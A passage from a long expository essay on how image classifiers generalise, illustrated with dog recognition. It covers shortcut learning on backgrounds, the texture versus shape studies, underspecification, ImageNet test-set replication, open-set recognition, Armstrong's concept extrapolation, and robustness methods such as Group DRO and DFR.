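In the many-to-many versions, pairs of breeds go with pairs of backgrounds. In the easy version, all the training images of bulldogs and dachshunds show dirt or jungle, and all those of labradors and corgis show snow or a beach. A network can't distinguish a bulldog from a dachshund by the background, so it has to learn something about the dogs themselves. But it could still use the background to choose the pair, and the dog's appearance only to choose between the two breeds. This rule scores 100% in training but 0% in the test, which swaps the pairs of backgrounds.

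Lynch and colleagues started with networks already trained on ImageNet and compared ordinary training with five methods meant to reduce dependence on such correlations. The table shows test accuracy for the larger of their two main networks, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional design. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version | Ordinary training | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| one-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 89.7% |
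| one-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 81.1% |
| one-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 67.8% |
| many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 68.9% |

Every method scored 98% to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. Changing the backgrounds lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 15 to 45 percentage points, a drop that the held-out test did not reveal. With ordinary training, the smaller ResNet-18 averaged 63.1% over the six versions, compared with 70.2% for the ResNet-50.

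The mistakes tended to match the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version, most training images of labradors show snow, and all the dachshunds in the test are on snow. The ordinary network's most common error was labelling a dachshund as a labrador.

These scores are still far above the 0% that a rule based only on the background would get, so the networks also used the dogs' appearance. Some of that knowledge must come from ImageNet, whose photos include many breeds in many settings, so the scores do not show what a network would learn from the Spawrious images alone. Lynch and colleagues also chose the difficulty levels according to how badly an ordinary network did, so the low scores on the harder versions are partly a result of that choice.

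### Disagreement between the tests

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods and found that methods that reduce reliance on one background often fail to do so on others. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another collection of photos grouped by context. Across all the methods, results on the two collections were negatively correlated.

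One possible reason is that the tests measure different things. Bell and colleagues estimate how much of a test's difficulty comes from the shortcut by training two versions of a network. One learns in the ordinary way. The other gives more weight to photos from rare groups, which penalises it for relying on the shortcut. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst group:

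*K* = ln [ *P*(correct labels, reweighted network) / *P*(correct labels, ordinary network) ].

A large *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. Waterbirds has a *K* of 1.32, while NICO++ has −0.47, so something other than a shortcut seems to make NICO++ hard. A test from the MetaShift collection, which uses photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, has a *K* of only 0.18.

Bell and colleagues propose that a useful test should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the test should agree most closely with tests that have a similar *K*. ImageNetBG, which is about the backgrounds of ImageNet photos, failed all three. Waterbirds and a copy of it that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds did best on the third condition.

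The third condition is less independent than it looks because it relies on *K*, which requires someone to have identified the shortcut and labelled it correctly in every photo. But the disagreement appears in the published scores whether or not one accepts *K*. A high score on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method would stop a dog classifier from relying on grass.

### Fur or outline?

A classifier can also learn a shortcut from the animal itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks recognise a cat by its shape or its fur. They made 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 classes, including "dog".

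Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The preference for texture depended on the training photos. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%. They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and not how the patches were arranged. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the right class was among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. On the repainted photos, its score fell to 10.0%. Small details are thus enough to fit many ImageNet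 labels, and training does little to make a network learn an animal's outline if the fur is enough to predict the label. Geirhos suggested in The Register's *Object-recognition AI* that the image collections may be too easy.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture bias that many researchers had for several years taken as an established fact about convolutional networks. They object that the repainted images carry pieces of outline and colour along with the texture. The texture also covers the background, which gives it an advantage over the object's shape in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. People gave their answers by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. More fundamentally, a network's choice between two conflicting cues does not show how much it depends on either of them in a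 normal photo.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shapes such as parts of the body. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered images. The table shows their accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

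| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Disrupting local shape hurt performance by far the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape. Better training made the same ResNet-50 much less sensitive to this disruption. A network trained on captioned images came closest to people.

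The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable than the comparison between people and networks. Burgert and colleagues measured that their smoothing filter left about half of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. The larger drop after shuffling may partly be due to shuffling removing more of the cue it targeted. They acknowledge that no filter completely removes one cue without affecting others, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

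Although their titles suggest less agreement, both studies find that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on small pieces of an image, such as patches of fur or the outline of an ear, much more than people do. The later study and the repainting experiment in the earlier one both give good reason to doubt that this is a fixed property of convolutional networks.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Geirhos told The Register that adversarial examples could still fool the network trained on repainted photos. These are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the alterations work by exploiting faint patterns that really do correlate with the labels.

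The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" began with a network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers altered each training photo slightly until this network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A photo of a deer might be relabelled "dog", although people would still see a deer. They trained a second network on these photos alone and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, the second network scored about 63%. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original photos gave about 95%.

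A stricter version used a fixed rule for the new labels. For example, every deer was labelled "dog" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would label ordinary dogs "frog" and get almost everything wrong. The second network still scored about 44%. It must have learned to recognise dogs from patterns that the alterations added to pictures of other things, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photos of dogs.

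Replies published the same year narrowed the conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a second network almost nothing about ordinary photos, so not every such example relies on useful patterns. Eric Wallace trained a network only on unaltered photos that another network had misclassified, labelled with that network's wrong answers, and it too learned to classify many ordinary photos. This suggests that part of the effect comes from the first network's mistakes, which contain information about the rule it has learned. In 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the faint patterns help with classification but help little with other training tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image.

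All of these replies are consistent with a network scoring far above chance on ordinary photos by using patterns that people do not perceive. A classifier that relies on such patterns passes a held-out test for the same reason as one that relies on grass. The patterns are harder to deal with than grass, because a person who sees the grass can photograph a dog somewhere else.

### Equal scores, different rules

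When several rules fit the source data equally well, chance can decide which one a network learns. In 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test photos, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded photos, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photos of the retina showed the same pattern when tested on photos from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

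Ribeiro and colleagues had already produced a small example with text. They added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of models until they found pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Because they searched for these pairs, the experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

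Underspecification makes held-out scores less useful for choosing a model, because the candidates score about the same. Training several copies and comparing their outputs on unusual images can expose the problem without new labels, unless all the copies have learned the same shortcut. For example, if they all rely on grass, they will all label a goat on a lawn as a dog.

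## Which kinds of generalisation does "dog" require?

A classifier that does well on held-out Kaggle pictures may still fail on a cartoon dog, a breed missing from the collection, or a goat standing on a lawn. People classify all of these correctly, so a classifier that had learned their concept of a dog would too. The table lists five ways new images can differ from the training photos, ordered roughly from near to far. The exception to this order is that features that appeared together in training can appear separately in new images at any distance.

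| New images | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| new photos from the same source | the individual pictures | how often each sort of picture appears |
| new settings and renderings | viewpoint, background, or medium (such as pencil) | the kinds of animal and object |
| new breeds | the kinds of dog | the style of photo and the kinds of non-dog |
| new non-dogs | the kinds of non-dog | the style of photo and the kinds of dog |
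| features that come apart | which features occur together | possibly everything else |

### New photos from the same source

By 2018, researchers had been comparing networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photos for almost a decade, and they might have picked designs that happened to suit those photos. People call this overfitting to the test set, which is a wider use of the word because the networks never train on the test photos.

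Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second CIFAR-10 test set and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Their larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), covered both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The new CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 photos from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. Two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. The new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's own. Paid online workers checked the labels, as they had for the original ImageNet.

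| Network | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every network did worse on the new photos. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts:

new test error − old test error
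= (error on the old source − old test error)
+ (error on the new source − error on the old source)
+ (new test error − error on the new source).

The first part of the drop is overfitting to the test set, the second is a difference between the two sources, and the third is luck in drawing the new photos. With 10,000 new photos, luck is unlikely to account for more than one percentage point, so it cannot explain a drop of 11.

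Nobody can measure the first two parts separately for a single network, but comparing many networks gives some evidence about them. Later designs lost the least accuracy on the new photos, even though they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test photos. If tuning were to blame, they should have lost the most. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new photos was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 it was close to 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points. An improvement of one point on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore went with an improvement of about 1.7 points on the new one. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder, and they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the photos they had collected.

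It was still unclear how the photos had become harder. To prevent this, the researchers had matched the two ImageNet test sets by selection frequency, the share of workers who pick a photo as an example of its class. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching was flawed, because the measured frequency is noisy with only about ten workers per photo. ImageNet's makers had already discarded most confusing photos, so an ImageNet photo picked by 8 out of 10 workers probably has a true frequency above 80%, while a new Flickr photo with the same score probably has a true frequency below 80%.

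Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land tails about half the time in later flips. When 40 workers looked at each photo, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this bias, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

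Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, nevertheless describes popular ImageNet classifiers as substantially overfitted, with a gap that accounts for errors on 20% or more of test photos. This conflicts less with Recht and colleagues' results than it seems to, because Rohlfs measures the drop from training accuracy, which includes the ordinary generalisation gap. Recht and colleagues compare two sets of photos that no network had trained on. Networks can have a large generalisation gap even if nobody has overfitted to the test set.

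Problems with the labels limit how much we can learn from a test score. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of ImageNet's validation photos, covering 625 classes that include the dog breeds. About 38% of the photos showed objects from more than one class, and 4.3% showed none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a further 9.5%, the original label was wrong.

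EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 96.4% on photos whose one correct label matched the original label, but 26.8% on photos whose one correct label differed from it. InternVL3.5, a general model that answers questions about images, was much weaker overall but scored 39.0% on the second group. This suggests that EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes, as networks did when Nakkiran and Bansal mislabelled CIFAR-10's dogs. A few points of accuracy near the top of the ImageNet ranking may therefore reflect how well a network matches the labels more than how well it recognises the objects.

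The drop on ImageNetV2 has shrunk since 2019 but has not disappeared. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network that learns from unlabelled images. With its weights frozen and a single final layer trained on ImageNet's labelled photos, it scores 88.4% on the original validation photos and 81.4% on ImageNetV2. The formula from 2019 would have predicted about 78% on ImageNetV2.

### New viewpoints, settings and renderings

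A dog seen from below, on a kitchen table or in a charcoal drawing is still a dog. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes three widely used test sets for such changes. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photos of objects in odd positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Of its 313 classes, 113 are also in ImageNet. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery and toys. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings that cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The drawings lack colour and most fur texture, so they are hard for a network that depends on either.

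When Barbu and colleagues introduced ObjectNet in 2019, they reported that leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The table shows how much results had improved by 2025, using DINOv3 and the largest model from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which learned from 5.4 billion images and the text that accompanied them online.

| Test | DINOv3, final layer trained on ImageNet | Perception Encoder, final layer trained on ImageNet | Perception Encoder, class names only |
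|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 88.4% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 81.4% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 79.0% | 80.2% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 91.1% | 92.2% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 71.3% | 71.9% | 76.5% |

The model in the last column is not trained on ImageNet labels and chooses the class whose name best fits the image. Its ObjectNet score counts only the classes shared with ImageNet and is not directly comparable with the other two. Scores on ImageNet-R are probably high partly because it has only 200 classes.

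Progress has been quick. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored 66.4% on ObjectNet and 81.1% on ImageNet-R under the same procedure. Drawings remain the weak point, but ImageNet is a demanding test of the concept "dog" because it treats more than a hundred breeds as separate classes. A network that mistakes a drawing of a husky for a malamute gets no credit for recognising a dog. Accuracy at telling dogs from non-dogs should be higher than any of these figures. ObjectNet can't measure this, because it contains household objects and no animals.

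It is less clear how far any of these networks has generalised from photos to drawings. The labels for the final layer came from ImageNet photos, but the rest of the network had already trained on many other images. A collection of 5.4 billion web images almost certainly includes many paintings and sketches of dogs. A medium that was new to an ImageNet classifier in 2019 may therefore be familiar to a network from 2025. If so, a high score shows that broad training works, but it is little evidence that the network can recognise dogs in an unfamiliar medium.

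### Breeds absent from training

Feldman's theory explains how a network can benefit from memorising the only Komondor in its training photos. If the photos include no Komondor, the network must rely on what the breed shares with other dogs.

How hard it is to recognise a new breed depends on how it differs from the breeds in the training set. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with forks. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between familiar examples. A six-tined fork is familiar in material, shape and lighting, but it has more tines than any fork in the training set. A two-tined wooden fork seen from underneath a glass table is unfamiliar in several respects at once. Similarly, a network trained on Chihuahuas and Great Danes has seen dogs both smaller and larger than a beagle, but it may never have seen anything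 like the cords of a Komondor's coat.

In 2020, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry introduced BREEDS, a group of benchmarks that isolates this problem. It uses ImageNet's hierarchy of classes, in which Dalmatians and beagles both come under "dog". Researchers label the photos by broad class, train a network on some of the narrower classes within each one, and test it on the others. One benchmark's 17 broad classes include dogs, wolves and foxes. All the photos come from ImageNet, so the test changes the kinds of animal but keeps the style of photo the same. Networks lost much of their accuracy on the kinds held back from training, far more than people did.

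The experiment requires control over every image a network is trained on. This is easy with ImageNet alone and close to impossible with billions of web images, which presumably include every recognised breed. A recent model's high score on a rare breed would therefore not be comparable with the results from 2020. It would show that the model can recognise the breed, which is useful in practice, but not that it could have done so without training on photos of it.

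### Non-dogs that training never showed

The concept also has to exclude things, including the foxes, wolves and sofas that are missing from the Kaggle collection. Researchers study a more general version of the problem as open-set recognition. The classifier has to label images from the classes it knows and reject images that belong to none of them. An ordinary classifier is badly equipped for this. It computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

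*p*(dog) = *e*^*z*(dog) / ( *e*^*z*(dog) + *e*^*z*(cat) ).

Suppose a photo of a fox gets a score of 2 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". The softmax formula gives "dog" a probability of about 95%. It gives the same probability when the scores are 12 and 9, because only the difference between them matters. The probability therefore shows which known class fits the photo better, but not whether either fits well.

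Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, describe the missing quantity in terms of probability. A standard classifier learns *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label given an image. A generative model learns the joint probability

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) × *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) expresses how typical the image is of the training photos. A low value is a warning that the label may be meaningless. Standard classifiers have no such value, so people substitute the distance between the new image's features and those of the nearest training photos.

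Some non-dogs resemble familiar dogs more closely than unfamiliar dogs do, so a classifier cannot always separate the two by distance from its training photos. In a made-up case, a new Labrador lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest training dog, a wolf at 2 and a Komondor at 4. If the classifier accepts anything within a distance of 3, it labels the wolf a dog and rejects the Komondor. Raising the limit to 5 admits both, and lowering it to 1.5 excludes both. No limit classifies all three correctly, so the classifier needs features that put the Komondor closer to the training dogs than the wolf is. Any classifier whose measure of similarity differs from ours therefore has a trade-off between recognising new breeds and rejecting new non-dogs.

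The usual measure of success is the probability that a randomly chosen image from a known class gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen image from an unknown one. Guessing gives 50%. There is no single best figure for dogs, because the result depends on which unknown classes the tester picks. A wolf is harder to reject than an aeroplane. Standard ImageNet scores don't measure the ability to recognise unknown classes. Kisel and colleagues found 1,345 photos that show none of the 1,000 classes, and they counted every answer on these photos as correct. This is fair for comparing classifiers that must always choose a class, but it gives no credit to a classifier that could tell the right answer was missing.

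Toy dogs raise a different difficulty, because people sometimes count them as dogs and sometimes don't. ImageNet-R includes toys among its renditions, so labelling a toy dog "dog" is correct on that test, but someone counting the animals in a shelter would call the same answer a mistake. A classifier cannot learn which use its labels follow just by getting better at recognition. *Broadening the training set for alignment* discusses whether a thing with two tines is really a fork, and suggests thinking carefully about how the system should classify such borderline cases, then including more of them in training.

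### Small black dogs and black rocks

A learner that had only ever seen small, black dogs could mistake any black rock for a dog. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, uses this case in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* to separate two things a learner might take from the same examples.

Armstrong starts with three sorts of definition. An intensional definition explains a concept through other concepts, as in "bachelors are unmarried males". An extensional definition lists every member, as in a list of the countries of the European Union. An ostensive definition points to some examples and leaves the learner to generalise. Many children learn "dog" ostensively, and photos labelled "dog" give a network the same kind of definition.

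A distinction is less than any of these. Let *E* be the environment, meaning the things the learner expects to meet, and let *T* be the members of *E* that belong to the concept. A distinction is a rule *d* with

*d*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is in *T*, and *d*(*x*) = 0 if *x* is in *E* but not in *T*.

This does not cover things outside *E*. Armstrong notes that there is only one distinction as a function on *E*, but many as algorithms, since different algorithms can compute the same function. A trained network is an algorithm in this sense, and it will produce an output for any image, even one unlike anything in *E*.

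Armstrong illustrates the difference with the story that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds. Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man, and Plato added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. The original phrase had worked well enough in Athens, where humans were the only featherless bipeds people normally met. Plato already had a concept of humans from examples, so he changed the phrase to fit it rather than consider whether the chicken might be human.

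In the dog example, the learner has met no other black animal and no other black object of that size, so "Is it small and black?" perfectly separates dogs from everything else it has met. The learner later meets dogs of all sizes and colours, and many black rocks. Someone extending the ostensive definition would then arrive at the ordinary concept, while someone extending the distinction would classify the rocks as dogs and the white poodles as non-dogs. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically fail outside their training distribution in this way, by learning a distinction that fits the old environment and applying it in a new one.

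The example is clear, but the diagnosis is too strong for image classifiers in general. Ordinary networks did far better on Spawrious than a rule based only on backgrounds would have, so they had learned to use both the background and the dog. The account also relies heavily on the word "natural". Armstrong says an ostensive definition extends to a natural category, and allows that there may be several candidates. Goodman's "grue" shows that examples alone do not make one extension more natural than another.

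Armstrong's partial answer is that people don't learn "dog" in isolation. They already know about living things, so they place the first dog they meet among the things that move, change posture and persist from one day to the next. Someone with that background would not mistake a rock for a dog, even if every dog they had seen was small and black. A commenter on the essay adds that pointing at a dog in the street also tells a child that the surrounding objects are not dogs. Labelled non-dogs do the same for a classifier, but they help only if some of them contradict the wrong rule. In the learner's first environment only the dogs are small and black, so no labelled non-dog contradicts the rule that small black things are dogs.

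### Does the order matter?

Armstrong also claims that the concept a learner ends up with can depend on the order in which it meets new environments. Suppose the learner starts with small black dogs and next meets wolves and Saint Bernards. It might extend "dog" to cover both, or leave out the Saint Bernards. If it then fixes that definition before meeting all the other dogs and animals, its final concept can differ between the two cases.

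| Route | Resulting concept |
|---|---|
| straight to the full range of dogs and animals | dogs |
| wolves and Saint Bernards first, both included | "dog-wolves" |
| wolves and Saint Bernards first, Saint Bernards left out | "small-dogs" |

One commenter accepts that order could matter in general but finds the dog example unconvincing, and admits to having no more intuitive one. The commenter gives no reason, but one possible reason is that someone who had included wolves at the middle stage would probably change their mind after seeing how the full range of animals falls into groups. Order matters only if the learner treats its earlier decision as fixed. A learner that keeps its original examples and starts again from them in each new environment reaches the same concept whatever the order.

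Both cases occur in machine learning. A developer who retrains a network from scratch on the original photos discards its earlier decisions. Having the network label the new photos and then training it on those labels keeps the earlier decisions in the training data, so a wolf that the network labelled "dog" at the middle stage becomes a training example of a dog at the next.

### When no number of source photos is enough

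Photos that include no foxes don't settle what to call a fox, and photos of Labradors don't settle what to call a Komondor. But a developer can learn something about these problems from the collection they already have. If it contains twenty breeds, the developer can train on fifteen and test on the other five. BREEDS does this kind of split with ImageNet. The developer can also hold out photos from unusual angles, or a few kinds of non-dog.

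This is impossible when two rules agree on every image in the source, as the grass rule and the dog rule do when the correlation is complete. However the developer divides the photos, both rules score 100% on every part. A little variation would change this. If the rules disagree on a share *q* of the source distribution, then

*P*(no photo among *m* separates the rules) = (1 − *q*)^*m*.

If *q* is 0.1%, there is a 14% chance that 2,000 photos include no useful example. With 20,000 photos, the chance falls to about two in a billion. If *q* is zero, any number of photos from the source will include no useful example, so collecting more of them or building a better test from them would not help.

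A few separating photos are not always enough either. The Waterbirds network fitted every exception in training and still misclassified many new ones. But a better training method can make use of such photos.

The other requirements become this one whenever the source lacks the relevant variety. The only non-dogs in the Kaggle pictures are cats, so the rules "dog" and "not a cat" label every picture identically, and no split into training and test sets can show how a network will treat a fox. A very small change can also separate two rules. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong puts a car repainted in a new colour at one end of a continuum and a change in basic physics at the other. The repainted car has an obvious label, but for a classifier that had seen only red cars, it would be the first image to separate colour from shape.

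Colour can mislead even networks that have seen a wide range of images. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, on pictures of fruit and vegetables. The model scored 81.0% on the ordinary test pictures and 51.3% on variants in which only the colours had changed. Its predictions for a yellow eggplant shifted towards "lemon". Adding descriptive attributes to the class names raised both scores by about four points, so the gap between them remained about 30 points. The correlation between colour and class was strong but not complete, since the web has some pictures of eggplants that are not purple. This version of CLIP was also old and small, so the figures don't show how today's best models would score.

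These failures are hard to prepare for by listing the possible rules in advance. Armstrong's example in the interview is a collection of images that each show one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros get the label "zero" and two ones get the label "one". Hundreds of rules fit these labels, because any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is enough to predict the label. People see two of them, one for the top digit and one for the bottom. Which rules are worth considering depends on the images that turn up later. If many of them show a zero above a one, the rules for the top and bottom digits predict different labels. If they show digits made from the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, the rules for the left and right halves do.

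Even without labels, such images show that two features can occur separately, but they don't show which feature the original labels referred to. An image of a zero above a one is compatible with both answers. Similarly, an unlabelled photo of a dog on sand shows that dogs can appear without grass, but not whether "dog" referred to the animal or the grass.

### Two wider surveys of generalisation

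Rohlfs distinguishes six levels of generalisation, ordered by how far a use departs from the original training. The last column gives examples for dogs.

| Level | What is new | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| samples | cases from the same population | new photos from the same source |
| distributions | cases from a different population | new breeds, or dogs on sand |
| domains | the relation between input and label | cartoons and sketches |
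| tasks | the question or the set of labels | naming the breed |
| modalities | the form of the data | recognising a bark |
| scopes | a need for meaning and general principles | explaining why a wolf is not a dog |

The lower levels match the requirements for "dog" fairly well, except in how they treat drawings. Rohlfs puts cartoons at the level of domains because the relation between pixels and labels changes so much that it is practical to treat it as a new target function. Someone who thinks of "dog" as a single concept would say the target function is the same and the classifier has learned only the part that applies to photos.

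Rohlfs has no separate level for images in which features that usually occur together appear separately, and discusses them under distributions. The example is a lion on a city block, which people recognise at once and some popular networks get wrong. This placement makes sense on a scale that measures how much the inputs, outputs and model have changed, because the image is an ordinary photo of a known class. But the scale does not measure whether the training photos could have ruled out the wrong answer. By that test, a lion in a street can be a harder case than naming a new breed, for which a handful of labelled photos may be enough.

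Ilievski and colleagues compare generalisation in people and machines, and distinguish three meanings of the word: the process of forming a concept from examples, the resulting concept or rule, and the use of that result on new data. The process can be abstraction from examples, extension of an existing concept to new situations, or analogy, which adapts a concept to a new context. Most mathematical guarantees concern abstraction, and they assume that the new data resemble the old. No general guarantee covers data from a different distribution.

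Ilievski and colleagues explain that people and networks generalise by different processes and arrive at different products. People can form a concept from a few examples because they draw on a lifetime of experience, while statistical learners extract patterns from a large sample. They conclude that statistical methods generalise only within the distribution they have observed. The results on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are hard to reconcile with that claim unless the observed distribution includes everything in the web-scale collections on which the networks first trained.

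A classifier undergeneralises when a change that should not matter alters its answer, such as an odd camera angle that makes it miss a dog. It overgeneralises when it ignores a difference that does matter and confidently calls a fox a dog. A rule based on the wrong features can do both. The rule "small and black" excludes a white poodle and includes a small black rock. Dropping "black" would include the poodle, but also small rocks of every other colour.

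## What can be added to the labelled photos, and does it work?

If every dog in a collection is small and black and nothing else is, more photos of the same kind will not correct the rule "small and black". Someone has to add information that the labels lack. This can be a few labelled exceptions, a record of where each photo came from, marks showing which part of a photo is the dog, or unlabelled photos from the place where people will use the classifier. Most tests of these additions concern backgrounds, because backgrounds are easy to control.

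### Labelled exceptions

The most direct addition is a labelled photo that contradicts the shortcut, such as a dog on sand. A collection can contain some of these and still teach the wrong rule, because a few exceptions hardly affect the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in their Waterbirds paper, gives them more influence. Someone first sorts the photos into groups by class and background. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

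max over groups *g* of *L*(*g*),

where *L*(*g*) is the average loss on group *g*. In practice, each group has a share *q*(*g*) of the total weight. Every step multiplies this share by *e*^(η*L*(*g*)) and rescales the shares to add up to 1, so the group with the highest loss gains influence.

In the earlier example, the grass rule was right on 95% of the photos and the shape rule on 90%, so the grass rule does better on average. But in the worst group, the grass rule is always wrong and the shape rule is still right 90% of the time, so Group DRO favours the shape rule.

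Group DRO can lose this advantage if the network memorises the training photos, because the loss is then near zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO worked well only with early stopping or unusually strong weight decay, both of which had lowered worst-group accuracy in ordinary training.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, retrains only the last layer of a normally trained network, using equal numbers of photos from each group. It relies on the earlier layers having learned features of both the bird and the background, so that only their weighting needs to change.

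Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested how much these methods depend on exceptions. They trained a ResNet-50 once on all 4,795 Waterbirds training photos and once without the 240 that show a bird on the less common background for its class. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the same test photos. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) is a variant of DFR that needs no record of the backgrounds, because it gives more weight to photos that the first network classified poorly.

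| Training method | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |

Removing the exceptions, which were 5% of the photos, turned DFR from the best of these methods into the worst. Only two groups remain, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The background rule makes no mistakes in either group, so its worst-group loss is as low as its average loss. A balanced set drawn from these two groups fits the background rule just as well, and AFR has no exceptions to find. All three methods make better use of photos that contradict a shortcut, so they need a dataset that contains some.

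Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method with the exceptions present and kept the same settings after removing the exceptions. Better tuning might have raised some scores in the last column, but the background would still fit all the remaining labels.

### Photos from several places

A developer who cannot say which feature is misleading may still know where each photo came from. If grass predicts the label much better in photos from a park than in photos from a town, that is a reason to distrust grass as a cue. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns this idea into a training objective. It trains the classifier to use features for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment, here the park and the town.

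Suppose grass gives the right label for 97% of the park photos and 87% of the town photos, while shape gives the right label for 90% of each. The best weight for each clue is again the logarithm of its odds of being right.

| Clue | Best weight, park | Best weight, town | Best weight, both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 3.48 | 1.90 | 2.44 |
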